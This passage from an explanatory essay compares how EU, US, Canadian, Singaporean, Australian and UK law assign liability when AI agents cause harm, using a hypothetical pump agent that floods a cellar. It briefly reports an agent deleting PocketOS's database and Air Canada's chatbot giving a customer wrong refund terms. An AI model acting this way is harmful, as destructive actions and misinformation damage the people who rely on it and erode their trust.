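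Other laws apply alongside the AI Act. If an agent handles personal data, the company that decides why and how to use the data remains responsible for it. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't change this. Under the NIS2 Directive, essential services such as energy and drinking water have cybersecurity duties, including giving an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. An organization could therefore have to report one faulty agent to several authorities.

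### Compensation for a defective agent

The revised Product Liability Directive is more useful than the AI Act to the householder who has to replace the boiler, because the AI Act's fines go to public authorities. The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

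The householder still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Nannini and colleagues therefore expect breaches of the AI Act to be strong evidence against agent providers. However, most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply, so a householder whose cellar floods in early 2027 can't rely on a breach of them.

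Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS would get nothing for its deleted database. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so Nannini and colleagues choose a poor example when they illustrate it with a financial agent whose stale data leads a client to sell at a loss.

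For everything else, victims depend on contracts and 27 national laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in October 2025. A study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead. Insurance could fill some of the gap, but Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are adding broad exclusions for AI.

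### Contracts, lawsuits and cars in the United States

In American contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. A two-line program that ordered spare parts would qualify.

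Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or the terms. If the utility's agent orders 1,000 valves when it needed ten, the utility can't escape the contract merely because nobody read the order. It might have other defences, such as that the seller knew the order was a mistake. The Act also protects a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. The Act has no equivalent rule for the agent's own errors.

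The official commentary compares an electronic agent to a tool and makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. That is a sensible starting point, but it settles only who is bound by a contract, and the householder had no contract with the pump agent.

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm involving AI. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make every developer liable, and the plaintiff still has to prove a case. Defendants can also still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

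AB 316 removes the incentive that worries Kolt, at least in its simplest form, because a company gains nothing in court by arguing that its agent was too independent to control. But a model developer could still argue, probably correctly, that the utility caused the flood by leaving out a float switch.

For automated vehicles, the United States relies more on continuing supervision. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, sets vehicle standards, requires companies to report crashes and can order recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and a separate commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers.

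After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Enforcement worked after the accident, partly because regulators knew whose car it was and could take away the company's permit. No comparable permit exists for an agent that runs a pump. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

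### A chatbot that promised a refund

A company can also be liable when its AI takes no action. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

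In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him.

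The chatbot only displayed text, so it was an interface rather than an agent. Moffatt bought the tickets himself, so he had to show that he had relied on what he read. The householder below the tank didn't rely on any statement or make any decision, so the chain of causes is simpler in that case. If Air Canada's software had issued the wrong refund without asking anyone, the dispute would have been about an agent's action, and the airline would probably have been the one trying to recover the money.

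The decision doesn't bind other courts and involved only C$812. People probably cite it so often because its reasoning is ordinary. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which required no new theory of AI.

### Singapore and Australia

Singapore has official guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to do four things:

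- assess the risks first and limit what the agent can reach
- make named people meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls throughout the agent's life
- give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly

A utility that followed this advice would have decided in advance who was responsible for the pump, and might have thought of the float switch. But the framework is voluntary. As it notes, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents under Singapore's existing laws.

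The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agentic AI, which includes its three kinds of human oversight, supplements Australia's technical standard for government bodies. It is guidance for public agencies and does not bind private companies. A separate government policy requires most federal agencies to name people accountable for their AI uses, but this is an internal government rule and gives no claim to a householder whose home was flooded.

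Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. If a judge has to decide whether a utility was careless, its lawyers will have trouble explaining why it ignored published advice. The guidance on industrial equipment from CISA and its partners could be used in this way.

### What has changed for robots

In 2025 Perlo and colleagues compared policies on embodied AI in the United States, the EU and the UK. They found that existing rules, mostly for industrial robots and self-driving cars, didn't cover the full range of risks. They called for mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability and plans for the economic and social effects. Progress since then is uneven:

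| Gap | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and certification | Open for general-purpose robots | Partly closed from January 2027, with AI requirements for machinery due by August 2028 | Open for general-purpose robots; a 2024 law sets up authorisation for self-driving cars |
| Liability | Open nationally; California has barred the autonomy defence | Largely closed for injuries and household property, for products sold after December 9, 2026 | Insurers pay first for self-driving cars; a review of product liability began in 2025 |
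| Economic and social effects | Open | Open | Open |

The EU has done the most. From January 2027, machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning need an independent assessment before sale, and their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space. That limit works for a robot arm behind a fence, but less well for a general-purpose household robot.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about responsibility than most laws on AI. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and an authorised company is responsible instead. This keeps the driver from taking the blame for the system's failures. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

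### Who pays for the cellar?

Suppose the flood causes €30,000 of damage in an EU country in 2028, and the agent builder put the agent on the market in 2027. The householder would probably claim against the utility first. Older water law may make this easy. In Germany, for example, the owner of a water supply network is generally liable for damage from escaping water without proof of fault. Under such a rule, the householder doesn't have to show what the agent did, or even that there was one. Elsewhere the householder may have to prove negligence, and the missing float switch would be the best evidence.

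The householder could also claim against the agent builder under the Product Liability Directive. A pump agent that leaves the pump running when its loop ends is probably less safe than people are entitled to expect. The builder can't reduce what it owes the householder by blaming the utility. The other parties are in different positions:

| Party | Best argument against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
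| Model developer | Its model stopped in the middle of a task | Probably not liable if it documented the length limit, since builders can plan for it |
| Agent builder | The harness left the pump running | Probably liable for a defective product |
| Tool supplier | The control software had no maximum running time | Liable only if that omission was a defect |
| Utility | It fitted no float switch | Liable under water law or for negligence |
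| Operator | Nobody looked at the alert | The utility would normally pay for an employee's mistake |

If both the utility and the builder are liable, the householder can generally collect the full €30,000 from either one. If the utility pays and a court assigns it 70% of the responsibility, the utility can recover €9,000 from the builder. But if their contract caps the builder's liability to the utility at €2,000, the utility bears €28,000. The cap doesn't affect the householder, because under the Directive manufacturers can't contract out of liability to victims.

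Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the cellar belonged to a shop and held only stock, the Directive wouldn't cover the damage. If the utility had built the agent itself, it would be the manufacturer as well as the deployer. If the agent had gone into service before December 9, 2026, the previous directive from 1985 would apply, which left unclear whether software alone is a product. The AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply, because an agent first sold in 2027 would be exempt unless its design had changed significantly or the exemption for public authorities had run out.

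In California, the householder could sue the utility, the builder and the others for negligence. AB 316 would stop all of them from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the builder could try to show that the missing switch was the real cause. Courts there disagree more about whether software is a product than about negligence, so a claim that the harness was defective would be less certain than in the EU. If the utility is public, the householder might also claim compensation, without proving negligence, for damage caused by how the utility chose to design or maintain its waterworks.

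In either place, the utility is the easiest party for the householder to pursue, because it owns the tank, it chose the agent, and the householder knows its address. It therefore has the strongest reason to ask the agent builder, before signing a contract, what happens to the pump when the loop ends.
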